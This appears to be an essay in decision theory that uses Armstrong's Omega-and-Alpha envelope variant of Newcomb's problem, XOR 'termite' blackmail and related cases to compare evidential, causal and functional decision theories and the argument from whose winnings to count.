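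The best choice in Drescher's problem is more sensitive to the odds on the digit. If *q* is the probability that his digit is zero, one-boxing beats two-boxing by $999,000 − $1,999,000 × *q*, which is $799,100 at his figure of 0.1. She should two-box if *q* is above about 0.49975. Her choice affects how likely she is to find a million in his box, and the odds on the digit determine which choice makes that likelier. Alpha's envelope is equally likely to be full whichever response she has, so the odds on his digit affect only how often she is offered the £10.

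## Whether the answer depends on what the predictor would otherwise have done

Nesov's calculation assumes that Alpha's envelope reaches you whether or not Omega comes, so that your response affects only the £10. Whether this assumption holds depends on Omega's *protocol*, the rule for what he does in every case, including those where his announcement would be false.

There are two such cases, the taker with a full envelope and the refuser with an empty one. Let *F* be what the taker with the full envelope ends up with, and *E* what the refuser with the empty envelope ends up with. If Omega makes the announcement whenever he truthfully can, then, judged before the coin toss,

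value of taking = ½ × F + ½ × £10

value of refusing = ½ × £1,000,000 + ½ × E

Taking is the better policy if *F* − *E* is more than £999,990. In Armstrong's problem *F* is £1,000,000 and *E* is nothing, so the difference exceeds this threshold by only £10. A small change in what happens to people who never hear the announcement can therefore make refusing the better policy.

| What happens when the announcement would be false | F | E | Taking is worth | Refusing is worth | In the 2010 thread? |
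|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omega stays away and you keep the envelope | £1,000,000 | £0 | £500,005 | £500,000 | Yes, in Armstrong's note |
| You get nothing | £0 | £0 | £5 | £500,000 | Yes, in a comment |
| Alpha tosses again until the announcement is true | £10 | £1,000,000 | £10 | £1,000,000 | No |
| Omega offers the £10 with the opposite announcement, if that one is true | £1,000,010 | £0 | £500,010 | £500,000 | Only as a remark, without the sums |

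Under policy reasoning, you take the note in the top and bottom rows and refuse it in the two middle rows. EDT and CDT don't use *F* or *E*. Once Omega has made his original announcement, refusing is a sure sign of a full envelope under all four protocols, so EDT refuses the note. The contents are also settled under all four, so CDT takes it.

### Omega stays away

Omega may not come every time he could. Suppose he visits a taker with an empty envelope only with probability *q*. Taking is then better by £5 × *q*. How often he visits refusers doesn't matter, because a refuser with a full envelope has exactly £1,000,000 whether Omega comes or not.

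One reader thought the solution depended on Omega's motives but later withdrew the point, rightly for this protocol. If Omega never visits people who would take the £10, his motives can eliminate the advantage of taking, but they can't make refusing better than taking.

### You get nothing

The reader who wrote a short program for the envelope problem and concluded that refusing was obviously right had labelled one branch "CONTRADICTION". It covered the cases in which the announcement would be false. Someone asked what that branch should do. The reply in *Omega's subcontracting to Alpha* was that the program had to be part of a larger one, because the problem didn't specify what Omega would do if he couldn't speak truthfully. The commenter gave the example that you would then get no money at all. They called the result Newcomb's problem with a coin toss to decide how the boxes are labelled,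 and one-boxed.

Under that rule, a taker with a full envelope loses the million. Takers therefore get £10 half the time, refusers get £1,000,000 half the time, and both otherwise get nothing. The £10 and the £1,000,000 are what takers and refusers would receive in the £10 version of Newcomb's problem, and the policy reasoner refuses here as she would there.

Another commenter reached much the same protocol by imagining two Omegas. If the announcement would have been false, the first would have brought you the envelope anyway and said nothing else, and the second wouldn't have come. The commenter would take the £10 from the first and refuse it from the second, and guessed that the problem was about the second. But Omega's staying away would deprive you of a million only if he were delivering the envelope, and someone replied that it had arrived before he did.

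A third reader favoured refusing unless Omega was more than 100,000 times as likely to make the offer to takers as to refusers (strictly, the threshold was the ratio of the two sums' utilities). This condition is correct if you get money only when Omega visits, since a visit is worth £10 to a taker and £1,000,000 to a refuser. It is wrong if Alpha sends the envelope whether or not Omega visits.

Omega can change the policy reasoner's answer without withholding the whole million. Suppose he stays away as in Armstrong's version, but bills every taker with a full envelope £20. *F* falls to £999,980, so taking is worth £499,995 and refusing is worth £500,000. The policy reasoner now refuses the £10 because of this bill, even though Omega never sends it to anyone he visits. EDT and CDT agents would both ignore the bill.

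### Alpha tosses again

Now suppose that whenever the announcement would be false, Omega has Alpha toss the coin again and fill or empty the envelope accordingly, until the announcement would be true. This takes two tosses on average. The envelope always ends up full for someone who refuses the £10 and empty for someone who takes it, so refusing is worth £1,000,000 and taking is worth £10. This is Newcomb's problem, because the prediction now determines the contents.

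The person in front of Omega cannot tell this protocol from Armstrong's. In both, a fair coin that has already landed decided what is in her envelope, and nothing she does now can change that. But when Alpha can toss again, the prediction determines which toss is the last. If a taker's coin first lands heads, she keeps her million and never meets Omega in Armstrong's version, whereas here she loses it because Alpha tosses again.

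A one-boxer who takes Armstrong's £10 can't justify it just by saying that a fair coin toss determined what was in the envelope. She also needs to know what happens to people whose coin lands the wrong way for the announcement. The match between refusing and finding a million is merely a selection effect if they keep what the coin gave them, but not if Alpha tosses again for them, because then nobody is left out of the sample.

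### Omega says something else

The opposite announcement is "I predicted that you will refuse this £10 if and only if the envelope is empty." Yudkowsky gave a similar announcement as an example of what Omega would have told him if he had been a refuser. A reader added that Omega might instead have stayed away.

If Omega can make either of two announcements, a policy must include a response to each. Suppose Omega makes the original announcement whenever it is true, makes the opposite one when only that one is true, and stays away when neither is true.

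| Response to the original | Response to the opposite | Envelope full | Envelope empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | Take | Hears the opposite, gets £1,000,010 | Hears the original, gets £10 | £500,010 |
| Take | Refuse | No visit, gets £1,000,000 | Hears the original, gets £10 | £500,005 |
| Refuse | Take | Hears the original, gets £1,000,000 | No visit, gets nothing | £500,000 |
| Refuse | Refuse | Hears the original, gets £1,000,000 | Hears the opposite, gets nothing | £500,000 |

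Someone who always takes the note gets a visit and £10 however the coin lands. The EDT agent is in the third row, since under the opposite announcement taking the note is evidence that the envelope is full. She never gets the £10, because Omega makes the announcement that leads her to refuse when her envelope is full, and there is no announcement he can truthfully make to her when it is empty.

Omega could also drop the "if and only if" and make a plain prediction. The commenter who had misunderstood the problem in three ways said that one thing they hadn't known was what Omega would have predicted in other circumstances. Armstrong called this irrelevant. The commenter disagreed, and described an Omega who visits refusers with empty envelopes, offers them £10 and says only that he predicts they will take it. They take it, because they refuse only when they hear the original announcement.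 *E* is then £10, and the two policies tie, as the commenter said, at £500,005 each. If Omega also makes the plain offer to takers with full envelopes, taking is again worth £5 more.

The commenter was right that Omega's other predictions affect the payoffs. They don't make refusing better in either of these versions, but they could in another. If Omega gave £20 to refusers with empty envelopes and changed nothing for anyone else, refusing would be worth £5 more than taking, even though everyone kept their envelope.

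### The Monty Hall problem

The better-known Monty Hall problem also depends on a rule that the player can't observe. There is a car behind one of three doors and a goat behind each of the others. You pick door 1. The game-show host opens door 3, shows you a goat and offers to let you switch to door 2.

The usual answer is that switching wins the car two times in three. This assumes that the host knows where the car is and always opens a door you didn't pick that has a goat behind it, choosing at random if there are two. If the car is behind door 2, he has to open door 3. If it is behind door 1, he opens door 3 only half the time. So what you saw was twice as likely if the car is behind door 2.

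A host who doesn't know where the car is and opens door 2 or door 3 at random is as likely to show you a goat behind door 3 when the car is behind door 1 as when it is behind door 2, so switching wins only half the time. If a host offers a switch only to people who have picked the car, switching always loses. You see the same open door and goat in all three cases.

Omega's protocol can matter in this way too. Suppose you think you are equally likely to take or refuse the £10, and Omega visits every refuser to whom he can truthfully make the announcement, but only a tenth of the takers to whom he can. After hearing the announcement, you should think the envelope is ten times as likely to be full as empty. If he visited the same fraction of both groups, the chances would be even.

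But this affects only what you believe before you take account of your choice. Given the announcement and your refusal, the envelope is certainly full, however often Omega visits anyone. So an EDT agent can decide to refuse the £10 without knowing Omega's protocol, unlike in the Monty Hall problem, where she has to know the host's rule to decide whether to switch doors.

In the Monty Hall problem, too, the best response is the same whether you choose a policy before the game or wait until you have seen the goat, because the host doesn't react to a prediction of whether you will switch. Omega does react to a prediction of your response, so planning ahead can give a different answer from deciding once he has arrived.

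### Doubt about the problem

A policy reasoner who isn't sure of the protocol has to weigh the possibilities. Let *k* be her probability, before any visit, that Alpha tosses again until the announcement is true, and suppose that otherwise Omega simply stays away. Then

value of taking = (1 − k) × £500,005 + k × £10

value of refusing = (1 − k) × £500,000 + k × £1,000,000

Refusing costs her £5 on average if Omega stays away and gains her £999,990 if Alpha tosses again, so it is the better policy if *k* is above about 1 in 200,000. If she worries instead about getting no visit and no money, refusing gains her only £499,995, and the break-even probability is 1 in 100,000.

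Omega's visit is evidence that Alpha tosses again, because Omega always comes if Alpha does and only half the time otherwise. If the probability that Alpha tosses again was about 1 in 200,000 before the visit, it rises to about 1 in 100,000 after it. One commenter under *Omega’s subcontracting to Alpha* used a threshold of this size, and would refuse the note unless more than 99.999% confident that taking it was the better choice.

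Another commenter who would refuse thought it speculative to assume that a choice about the £10 would alter Omega's visits. Omega might be going fishing for a few hundred years or feeling generous, or the commenter might have misunderstood the problem. Only some of these doubts favour refusing, because the commenter needed some chance that refusing brings the million. If Omega is away fishing, he makes fewer visits, which can't make refusing better.

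One reader suggested that a smaller ratio between the two payments would make the problem clearer. *Omega’s subcontracting to Alpha* replied that the ratio was deliberately large, but not so huge that "all my theories are wrong!" would dominate. For most people, though, that doubt would dominate. At the moment of the visit, the break-even probability is £10 divided by the million, or 0.001%, and few readers could be 99.999% sure that they had understood a puzzle like this.

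Armstrong's joking offer of a £100,000 cheque handles the difficulty better. The break-even probability rises to 1 in 10 at the visit, or 1 in 19 beforehand. If everyone is certain of Armstrong's protocol, the ratio doesn't affect the policy reasoner's choice, because taking is ahead by half of whatever Omega offers. A smaller ratio would therefore test the same principle while making doubt matter less.

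The argument from doubt might fail if misreadings in the other direction were equally likely. For example, you might have misheard Omega, who really made the opposite announcement, and Alpha might have kept tossing until that announcement was true. Takers would then get £1,000,010 and refusers nothing. Let *m* be the probability of a mistake of this kind. For small probabilities, refusing is still better if *k* exceeds *m* by more than about 1 in 200,000. If *k* is 1 in 1,000, *m* would have to be at least 99.5% as large as *k* to cancel its effect.

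There is no obvious reason to expect such a close match. Omega's sentence mentions refusing and the million together, so it is easier to think that refusing brings the million than that taking does. The mistakes in the thread fit this. Some readers thought that Omega controlled the envelope, which favours refusing. Others assumed that you didn't get to keep what was in it, which leaves only the £10 at stake. None of the recorded misreadings implied that taking the note brings the million. The doubts therefore don't seem to cancel out, and a policy reasoner with ordinary doubts about her understanding should refuse £10 at these odds.

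Uncertainty about which of these protocols Omega follows doesn't change a causal theorist's choice, because the contents are settled before she chooses under all of them. Her choice could change only if she doubted that they were settled. Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* describes a case in which you don't know whether the predictor has already acted or will wait to see what you choose. If you expect to take both boxes, you have reason to think he is still waiting, so your choice will affect the contents and you should take only one. If you expect to take one, you have reason to think he has already acted, so you should take both.

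A causal theorist facing the envelope avoids that trouble if her doubt doesn't depend on what she expects to do. Suppose she thinks Alpha may be waiting to hear her answer and will put the million in only if she refuses. CDT then tells her to refuse the £10 if she puts the chance of this above 1 in 100,000.

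## The same structure used to demand money

Omega offers money, so someone who responds badly loses at most a £10 gift. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein used the same structure for a case they called Evidential Blackmail, in which the predictor asks for money.

A computer program has made a fortune trading stocks. There are rumours about the head of a company it has invested in, and it estimates a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would force him out and cost the program $150 million. An AI researcher, known to be honest, has the program's source code and can predict perfectly how it would respond to a message. The researcher finds out whether there will be a scandal, then sends a message asking for $100 million only if either there will be no scandal and the program would pay, or there will be a scandal and the program would not pay. The researcher explains all this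 in the message, but doesn't say which of the two cases is true.

If the program follows EDT, it pays. Given the message, paying means there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, while refusing means there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. But a program that pays gets the message 99.6% of the time, so its expected loss before any message is 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million. A program that refuses loses money only if there is a scandal, and its expected loss is $600,000.

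### The termite letter

The better-known version is XOR Blackmail. In Yudkowsky and Soares's telling, a homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An infallible predictor, greedy but honest, learns whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay him $1,000 on receiving his letter. He sends the letter if and only if either the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she won't. She has just received the letter, which explains this rule.

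XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two statements is true. In the letter, those statements are "you will pay" and "you have termites". Omega's announcement uses the opposite operation, XNOR, but only the wording differs, because the letter mentions the bad possibility and Omega mentions the good one. The predictor could have written instead that she will pay if and only if her house has no termites.

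| Envelope problem | Termite letter |
|---|---|
| Full envelope | Sound house |
| Empty envelope | Termites |
| Refusing the £10 | Paying the $1,000 |
| Taking the £10 | Keeping the $1,000 |
| Omega makes the announcement | The predictor sends the letter |
| Omega stays away | No letter comes |

Yudkowsky objects to the name because this isn't what people normally mean by "blackmail". A blackmailer threatens to do something if you don't pay, but this predictor didn't bring the termites and won't bring any. The name does fit the impression a quick reading of the letter gives, that keeping the money would bring termites. If the predictor infested the houses of people he expected to refuse, his prediction would affect the house, as it affects the box in Newcomb's problem, and a policy reasoner could have good reason to pay.

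Suppose that 1% of houses have termites. The four cases are as follows.

| Householder | House | Letter? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | Sound (99%) | Yes | $1,000 |
| Would pay | Termites (1%) | No | $1,000,000 |
| Would not pay | Sound (99%) | No | $0 |
| Would not pay | Termites (1%) | Yes | $1,000,000 |

Someone who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. For someone who would not, it is 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Both are equally likely to have termites. The predictor collects the $990 difference, on average, from each person who would pay.

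### What the predictor gains

Without a predictor, everyone in the termite story would expect to lose $10,000. With one, people who refuse to pay still expect to lose $10,000, and people who pay expect to lose $990 more. In the envelope problem, everyone would average £500,000 without Omega. With Omega, people who refuse the £10 still average £500,000, and people who take it average £5 more. So an EDT agent who refuses Omega's £10 is no worse off than if she had never met him, but one who pays when she gets the termite letter is poorer than if there had been no predictor.

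Her willingness to pay also gives him a reason to write. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a competent predictor can reliably extract money from an EDT agent by sending her "cleverly-crafted items of good news". She would pay any sum below $1,000,000, not just $1,000. If he asked for $999,999, her expected loss before any letter would be about $999,999, of which the termites account for only $10,000. He also makes more money when the disaster is unlikely, since he collects only when the house is sound. He can repeat the scheme with other possible disasters, such as a damaged roof.

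The letters he sends to non-payers earn him nothing, but he needs the rule that produces them. If everyone knew that he wrote only to payers with sound houses, no recipient would ever refuse, so refusing would not be a sign of termites and EDT could not assign it a value.

EDT recommends paying even if the predictor sometimes makes mistakes. If 1% of houses have termites and he is right 99% of the time, both about people who would pay and about people who would refuse, a woman who gets the letter and refuses has a 50% chance of termites and an expected loss of $500,000. If she pays, her chance of termites is about 1 in 9,800 and her expected loss, including the payment, is about $1,102. At this termite rate, EDT recommends paying as long as the predictor is right more than about 51.3% of the time.

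His mistakes do limit which fears he can use, a limit an infallible predictor would not face. Suppose termites affect only one house in a million and he is still 99% accurate. Nearly all the non-payers who hear from him are then people he misjudged, so refusing has an expected loss of only about $99, and an EDT agent would keep her $1,000.

### Two reasons for not paying

A CDT agent keeps her money for the same reason she takes Omega's £10. The house either had termites or didn't before she opened the letter, and paying costs her $1,000 in both cases.

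An FDT agent keeps her money because, as with Omega's visits, her response affects only the circumstances in which the letter comes, not whether the house is sound.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017) gives this explanation, but its arithmetic doesn't quite follow it. Its FDT agent says that if there are termites and she were to pay, she would lose $1,001,000. But FDT assumes that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and not written, so she would lose only $1,000,000. CDT would give the $1,001,000 figure, because it holds the letter fixed. Under FDT, paying and refusing are equally bad if there are termites, and paying is $1,000 worse if there are none, so she should still refuse.

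The paper uses the letter in place of an older example, the smoking lesion, in which a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them lung cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. EDT seems to recommend giving up cigarettes, much as it seemed to recommend that Coco give up chocolate. Yudkowsky and Soares think philosophers should abandon the example because it requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires and is unfair to EDT. In a population of EDT agents, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation. The termite letter avoids both problems, because the householder can know exactly what she wants and the predictor's rule guarantees the correlation whatever anybody else does.

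The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published much of the early work on FDT, made a stronger claim when it announced the paper. According to its announcement, *New paper* (2017), the changes that would let EDT recommend smoking in the lesion case can't stop it from paying. That is true of the tickle defence, and of ratification if the predictor foresees last-minute slips. But it isn't true of the repair in *Egan and Agents*, which gives termites the same probability whether she pays or not, and so lets her keep the money. The 2017 abstract of *Cheating Death in Damascus* also called the counterexamples to EDT and CDT "fatal", but the abstract of the journal version (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) doesn't use that word.

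A program can also end up refusing for a very bad reason, namely that it is almost sure it will pay. Suppose an evidential program goes through many rounds of the termite problem, with termites in one round in a thousand, and learns the odds from experience. To keep testing its options, it does the opposite of what it expects whenever it is more than 95% sure what it will do. If it paid in 5% of all rounds, it would have paid in response to at least 98% of its letters. A new letter would then make it more than 95% sure that it was about to pay, so its rule would make it refuse. The predictor foresees this and usually doesn't write, so the program can pay in at most about 2% of rounds.

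CDT is also vulnerable to extortion. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes another case, Counterfactual Blackmail, in which the researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the trading program at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the program can stop it only by sending $100 million. The crash would hurt the researcher too, so the researcher releases the virus only if quite sure that the program will pay. Once the virus is out, a CDT program pays because doing so saves it at least $50 million, and so does an EDT program. If the program would predictably refuse, the researcher would not release the virus.

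So being open to exploitation doesn't by itself favour CDT over EDT. But the two theories recommend paying in different circumstances. The program's payment to stop the virus does prevent a crash, whereas the householder's $1,000 doesn't prevent anything. If the program made a mistake, it was being the kind of program that would pay.

### Accepting the payment

An evidentialist may be happy to pay. Of the people who receive the letter, those who pay have a sound house and lose $1,000, while those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Since the householder has the letter, she may think she should compare herself only with these people. Someone who refuses Omega's £10 can likewise say he should compare himself only with the people Omega visits.

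This position is consistent, but it looks weaker if we ask what the $1,000 buys. Suppose two householders have no termites, know the predictor is at work, and know fairly well how they would respond to a letter. The one who would pay gets a letter, concludes that she has no termites, and sends the $1,000. The other gets no letter and reaches the same conclusion without paying.

If both houses have termites, the non-payer gets a letter that amounts to a free warning. The payer gets no letter and has to notice that none came. In each case the two women can learn the same thing about their houses, so paying buys no extra information.

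The evidentialist can answer that she claimed only that, once she has the letter, paying is a sign of a much better outcome than refusing. That is still true, and she never claimed to be buying information. To persuade her to refuse, someone would have to convince her that her decision should also take into account the people who didn't get a letter.

### Choosing before the letter comes

She can count them by applying EDT to policies instead of acts. Before the post arrives, her chance of termites is 1% whichever policy she has, so the expected loss is $10,990 if her policy is to pay and $10,000 if it is to refuse. She therefore chooses to refuse. This calculation uses conditional probabilities throughout and no causal reasoning, but it takes those probabilities from before the letter arrives.

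The ordinary EDT agent agrees with it until she opens the letter. Before opening it, she would pay her bank up to $990 to block any payment to the predictor. After opening it, she would pay nearly $999,000 to have the block removed, provided that an infallible predictor had taken the removal into account. Her aims haven't changed, and she always knew that a letter might come.

Isaacs and Levinstein describe a similar reversal. In their example, a company predicts migraines and warns its customers the day before one. For an extra fee, it will also send false warnings at random, so that a warning is less alarming. EDT doesn't recommend paying the fee, since the customer would have just as many migraines. But once she has received a warning, she would be glad to learn that she had paid the fee. Likewise, the householder has no wish to be a payer before the letter comes, but hopes she is one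 when it does.

The evidentialist can solve this problem by reasoning about policies, but she must then give up part of her theory. Under EDT she should use everything she has observed, and she must now set aside the letter she is reading. If she is a committed non-payer, she must also refuse to pay while certain that she has termites. She may accept that, but she would have to take Omega's £10 for the same reason.

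### Being the predictor's simulation

Another reply tries to reach the same answer while letting the householder take the letter into account. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, supposes that a predictor may simulate you to find out what you would do. The simulated person must be unable to tell that she is in a simulation, or her answer wouldn't help the predictor. So when you read the letter, you might be the simulation, whose answer helps determine whether the real householder gets a letter. Treutlein thinks this uncertainty makes decision theories "more updateless".

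The reply works only if the predictor runs a simulation detailed enough to have thoughts like yours. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that he might work from a mental model or from notes on scratch paper, and notes don't have thoughts. The reply also depends on what the simulated reader cares about. She has no house, so if she cares only about her own money, she has no stake in the result. The possibility of being simulated then doesn't change the calculation, and EDT recommends paying as before.

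Suppose the simulation is detailed enough and the reader cares about what the real householder loses. The predictor runs one simulation of each householder reading the letter, whether or not he then sends it. Suppose also that there are 10,000 payers and 10,000 non-payers, with 100 infested houses in each group, and that the reader thinks she is equally likely to be having any of the readings in her group, simulated or real.

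| | Simulated readings | Real readings | Readings linked to termites | Chance of termites | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payers | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 0.5% | $6,020 |
| Non-payers | 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 2.0% | $19,802 |

EDT still recommends paying. Including the simulated readings narrows the gap between the chances of termites for payers and refusers from 100 percentage points to about 1.5. Some gap remains because the real letters still go to sound houses when the reader pays and infested houses when the reader refuses. Since 1.5% of a million dollars is $15,000, paying $1,000 still looks better. By the same method, refusing the £10 in the envelope problem is worth about £666,667 and taking it £333,340, so EDT still recommends refusing.

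The result changes if she counts houses instead of readings. The predictor always runs the simulation, so every householder has at least one reading, and finding herself reading the letter doesn't rule out any house. Her chance of termites therefore stays at 1% whether she pays or refuses. Her expected loss is again $10,990 if she pays and $10,000 if she refuses, so EDT recommends refusing.

Isaacs and Levinstein discuss this way of counting because it would also stop John, their prisoner, from paying his dollar. This way of counting follows from what they call the Relevance Limiting Thesis, on which an experience can rule out possibilities in which nobody has it but can't otherwise change how likely the possibilities are. They report a general consensus that the thesis is false. To show why, they replace each green flash with green, green, red and each red flash with green, red, red. John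 is now certain to see both colours, so the thesis implies that he can't learn anything about the coin from a flash, even though red is more common if he is going to be tortured.

Adopting the thesis anyway would be convenient for the evidentialist, since it gets her out of paying. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* objects to the similar move of rejecting a rule for this kind of updating because it works badly with EDT. The essay argues that such rules have their own justification as accounts of what to believe, and that anyone who thinks one is wrong should argue against it on those grounds. This seems right, since the probability that the householder is a simulation shouldn't depend on which answer would save her $1,000.

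Counting houses also protects her less than it appears to. Isaacs and Levinstein make one light bright and the other dim for John, and coloured paper can do the same job here. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin to decide which letter is blue and which is white, the simulated one or the real one, and that she would respond the same way to either colour. She is looking at a blue letter. Among the payers, all 9,900 sound houses have a blue reading, but only 50 of the 100 infested ones do, since their only reading is the simulated one. Among the non-payers, all 100 infested houses have a blue reading, but only 4,950 of the sound ones do. If she counts only the houses where someone reads a blue letter, the chance of termites is again 0.5% for payers and 2.0% for non-payers, so she pays.

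If she counts readings, EDT's recommendation also depends on how many simulations the predictor runs. More simulations make the real letters a smaller share of all readings, which brings the chances of termites for payers and non-payers closer together. At 19 simulations per householder, the expected losses are about $10,495 for paying and $10,521 for refusing, so EDT recommends paying. At 20, they are about $10,519 and $10,495, so it recommends refusing. A predictor who wanted her money would therefore run fewer than 20 simulations per householder, which would change nothing about her house or her letter.

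## Whose winnings should be compared

One-boxers' simplest argument seems to need no theory. They point out that people who take only the closed box mostly leave with a million, while people who take both mostly leave with a thousand, and they say that two-boxers ought to be rich if they are so clever. Lewis reported this taunt in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* and answered that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He was following Gibbard and Harper, who held that a good predictor can make irrational people rich by rewarding irrationality, and that their money doesn't show they chose well.

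Lewis regretfully called the exchange a standoff. He would have liked to direct the same taunt at evidentialists by describing a predictor who openly rewards whatever choice EDT condemns. No such predictor is possible, because once an agent believes that a choice will bring her a million, EDT recommends it. An evidentialist therefore never has to choose while expecting people who choose otherwise to come out far richer. This holds when we count only the people Omega visits, but not when we also count those he doesn't.

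### Equal opportunities

In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Ian Wells develops the causalist reply with a case he calls Bluecomb. An observer looks at you and puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if he judges that your eyes are blue. You know your own eye colour. Suppose blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers get rich because of their eye colour, and each would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

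Wells thinks the same is true of Newcomb's problem. If the predictor uses a brain scan, one-boxers get their million because they have whatever neural property he looks for. On this view, winnings are a guide to good choices only when both groups had the same opportunities. A one-boxer can object that the neural property, unlike eye colour, is part of what makes her choose as she does, but the two sides already disagree about whether that matters.

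Isaacs and Levinstein describe the causalist's preferred comparison, which groups people by how much money is in the room when they walk in. Two-boxers do better than one-boxers both among people whose room has only a thousand dollars and among those whose room has a million and a thousand. We can sort the people with envelopes in the same way, assuming that Omega is infallible and visits whenever he truthfully can.

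| People compared | Takers average | Refusers average |
|---|---|---|
| Those Omega visits | £10 | £1,000,000 |
| Those with full envelopes | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Those with empty envelopes | £10 | £0 |
| Everyone | £500,005 | £500,000 |

Refusers are ahead only in the top row, where the opportunities are as unequal as possible because only refusers had full envelopes.

Nesov's comparison with selling a food supplement to lottery winners shows why this row is a worse guide than the figures for Newcomb's problem. In Bluecomb, having blue eyes at least brings people money. But the refusers had their money before Omega came, just as the lottery winners had theirs before they bought the supplement.

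In the bottom row, everyone had the same even chance of a full envelope, so the comparison meets Wells's condition, and takers are ahead.

### Can a one-boxer count everyone?

The evidentialist has a reason to look only at the people Omega visits. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer called Erica and a two-boxer called Chloe argue about a game show. Chloe brings up Fred, who played an earlier round with both boxes transparent. He saw a million in one box and $1,000 in the other, and took only the million. Fred ended up richer than Erica, whose box was visibly empty, yet both women think he was wrong to leave the $1,000.

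Erica says her winnings and Fred's aren't comparable. Two people face the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires, and Fred saw a million where she saw an empty box. By her rule, someone who has heard Omega's announcement shouldn't compare herself with people who haven't.

Chloe eventually answers that a choice should be judged by how much wealth it creates, not by how much the chooser ends up with. By that standard, a taker who met Omega repeatedly would create £10 each time that a refuser would pass up.

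We now have three ways to choose whom to compare, and they give different advice.

| Whom to compare | Newcomb's problem | The envelope | Fred's visible million |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the same evidence | Take one box | Refuse the £10 | Take both boxes |
| People with the same contents | Take both boxes | Take the £10 | Take both boxes |
| Everyone, counted from before the prediction | Take one box | Take the £10 | Take one box |

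The rows match EDT, CDT and policy reasoning. A one-boxer can therefore use the argument from results in Newcomb's problem and still take Armstrong's £10, as long as she counts everyone's winnings in both problems. But she then has to say that Fred was right to leave $1,000 he could see, because people who would do the same more often find $1 million. Many one-boxers won't accept that, and if they follow Erica instead, they should refuse the £10.

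This also means that the winnings can't settle which theory is correct. The argument is appealing because it seems only to count money, but we have to decide whose money to count, and the theories differ on that.

Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, argues that evidentialists can't coherently rely on the argument. In his example, only you see how a fair coin lands. You say "Up" or "Down", and a demon who has predicted your strategy guesses how the coin landed. "Up" is plainly better if the coin landed heads. If it landed tails, an EDT agent says "Down", which she expects to bring 44 points rather than 34. But her answers differ between heads and tails, which reveals the result to the demon, and she averages 42 points. Agents who follow a version of CDT that Gallow defends say "Up" in both cases, so the demon has to guess at random, and they average 127.

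Much of that lead comes from a 400-point prize for fooling the demon when the coin lands heads. If the prize were below 60 points, EDT would earn more. Yet the two theories disagree only about what to say after tails, when nobody can win the prize.

Weatherson concludes that comparing winnings shows which theory it would have been best to adopt at the outset. Under both EDT and CDT, you choose by what can still happen, so neither should be judged that way. He says his example doesn't count against defenders of theories like FDT who argue from winnings, though he thinks those theories face other objections. His conclusion fits the envelope case well, because the £5 is a reason to have been a taker all along, but only a policy reasoner treats it as a reason to take the note now.

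### Paying to become a taker

Suppose an EDT agent expects an envelope from Alpha and knows that Omega may come. She would rather be a taker, since takers average £5 more, but she can foresee that she will refuse the note once she hears the announcement. Like the householder before the termite letter arrives, she therefore has reason to guard against her own later choice. She would pay up to £5 for a contract that forces her to accept the note, provided Omega's prediction takes the contract into account.

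If Omega then came, she would want to get out of it. She would pay up to £999,990 for her release, again provided Omega had foreseen this. (If she expected to buy her release, she wouldn't pay for the contract in the first place.)

A CDT agent doesn't need the contract, because she would take the note anyway. If the contract is binding and costs £4, the EDT agent ends up with £999,996 or £6, and the CDT agent with £1,000,000 or £10. Both accept the note if Omega offers it, but the EDT agent is £4 poorer however the coin lands.

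Wells's main case has this structure with larger sums. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice. You can take the box for free or pointlessly pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast which you will do and has set a light.

| | Predicted that you take it free | Predicted that you buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheque in the box | Light on | Light on or off, by a coin toss |
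| Invoice in the box | Light on or off, by a coin toss | Light off |

Like Omega's visit, the light depends on both the prediction and the contents, which don't affect each other. If the predictor is perfect, EDT assigns these values.

| What the agent has seen | Buying the box | Taking it free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Nothing yet | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

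An EDT agent who looks at the light buys the box whether the light is on or off. Before looking, she expects that to cost her $2,000 on average. Wells lets her pay a $2,000 fee to choose without looking. She pays it, takes the box for free and loses an average of $1,000. A CDT agent pays no fee, looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains an average of $1,000. Wells thinks a causalist can fairly ask the evidentialist, "when it's fair, why ya poor?", because both agents have the same chance of a cheque.

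Arif Ahmed replied in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) that Wells hasn't described a decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed finds four decision problems that the example could describe, and says that followers of EDT do at least as well as followers of CDT in each. As Weatherson explains the objection, the two agents have different evidence when they decide about the fee, because one knows that she will buy the box if she looks and the other knows that she won't.

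Weatherson thinks this objection would also rule out the one-boxer's original argument, since a one-boxer expects a full box and a two-boxer expects an empty one. The objection applies to the £4 contract too, because only the EDT agent expects to refuse the note. But she expects to refuse it only because she follows EDT, so it is hard to see why EDT isn't responsible for the £4.

Another defence is that she loses money only because she can't bind herself for free. Wells answers that the CDT agent can't bind herself either and still does better.

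### Is the change of mind a fault?

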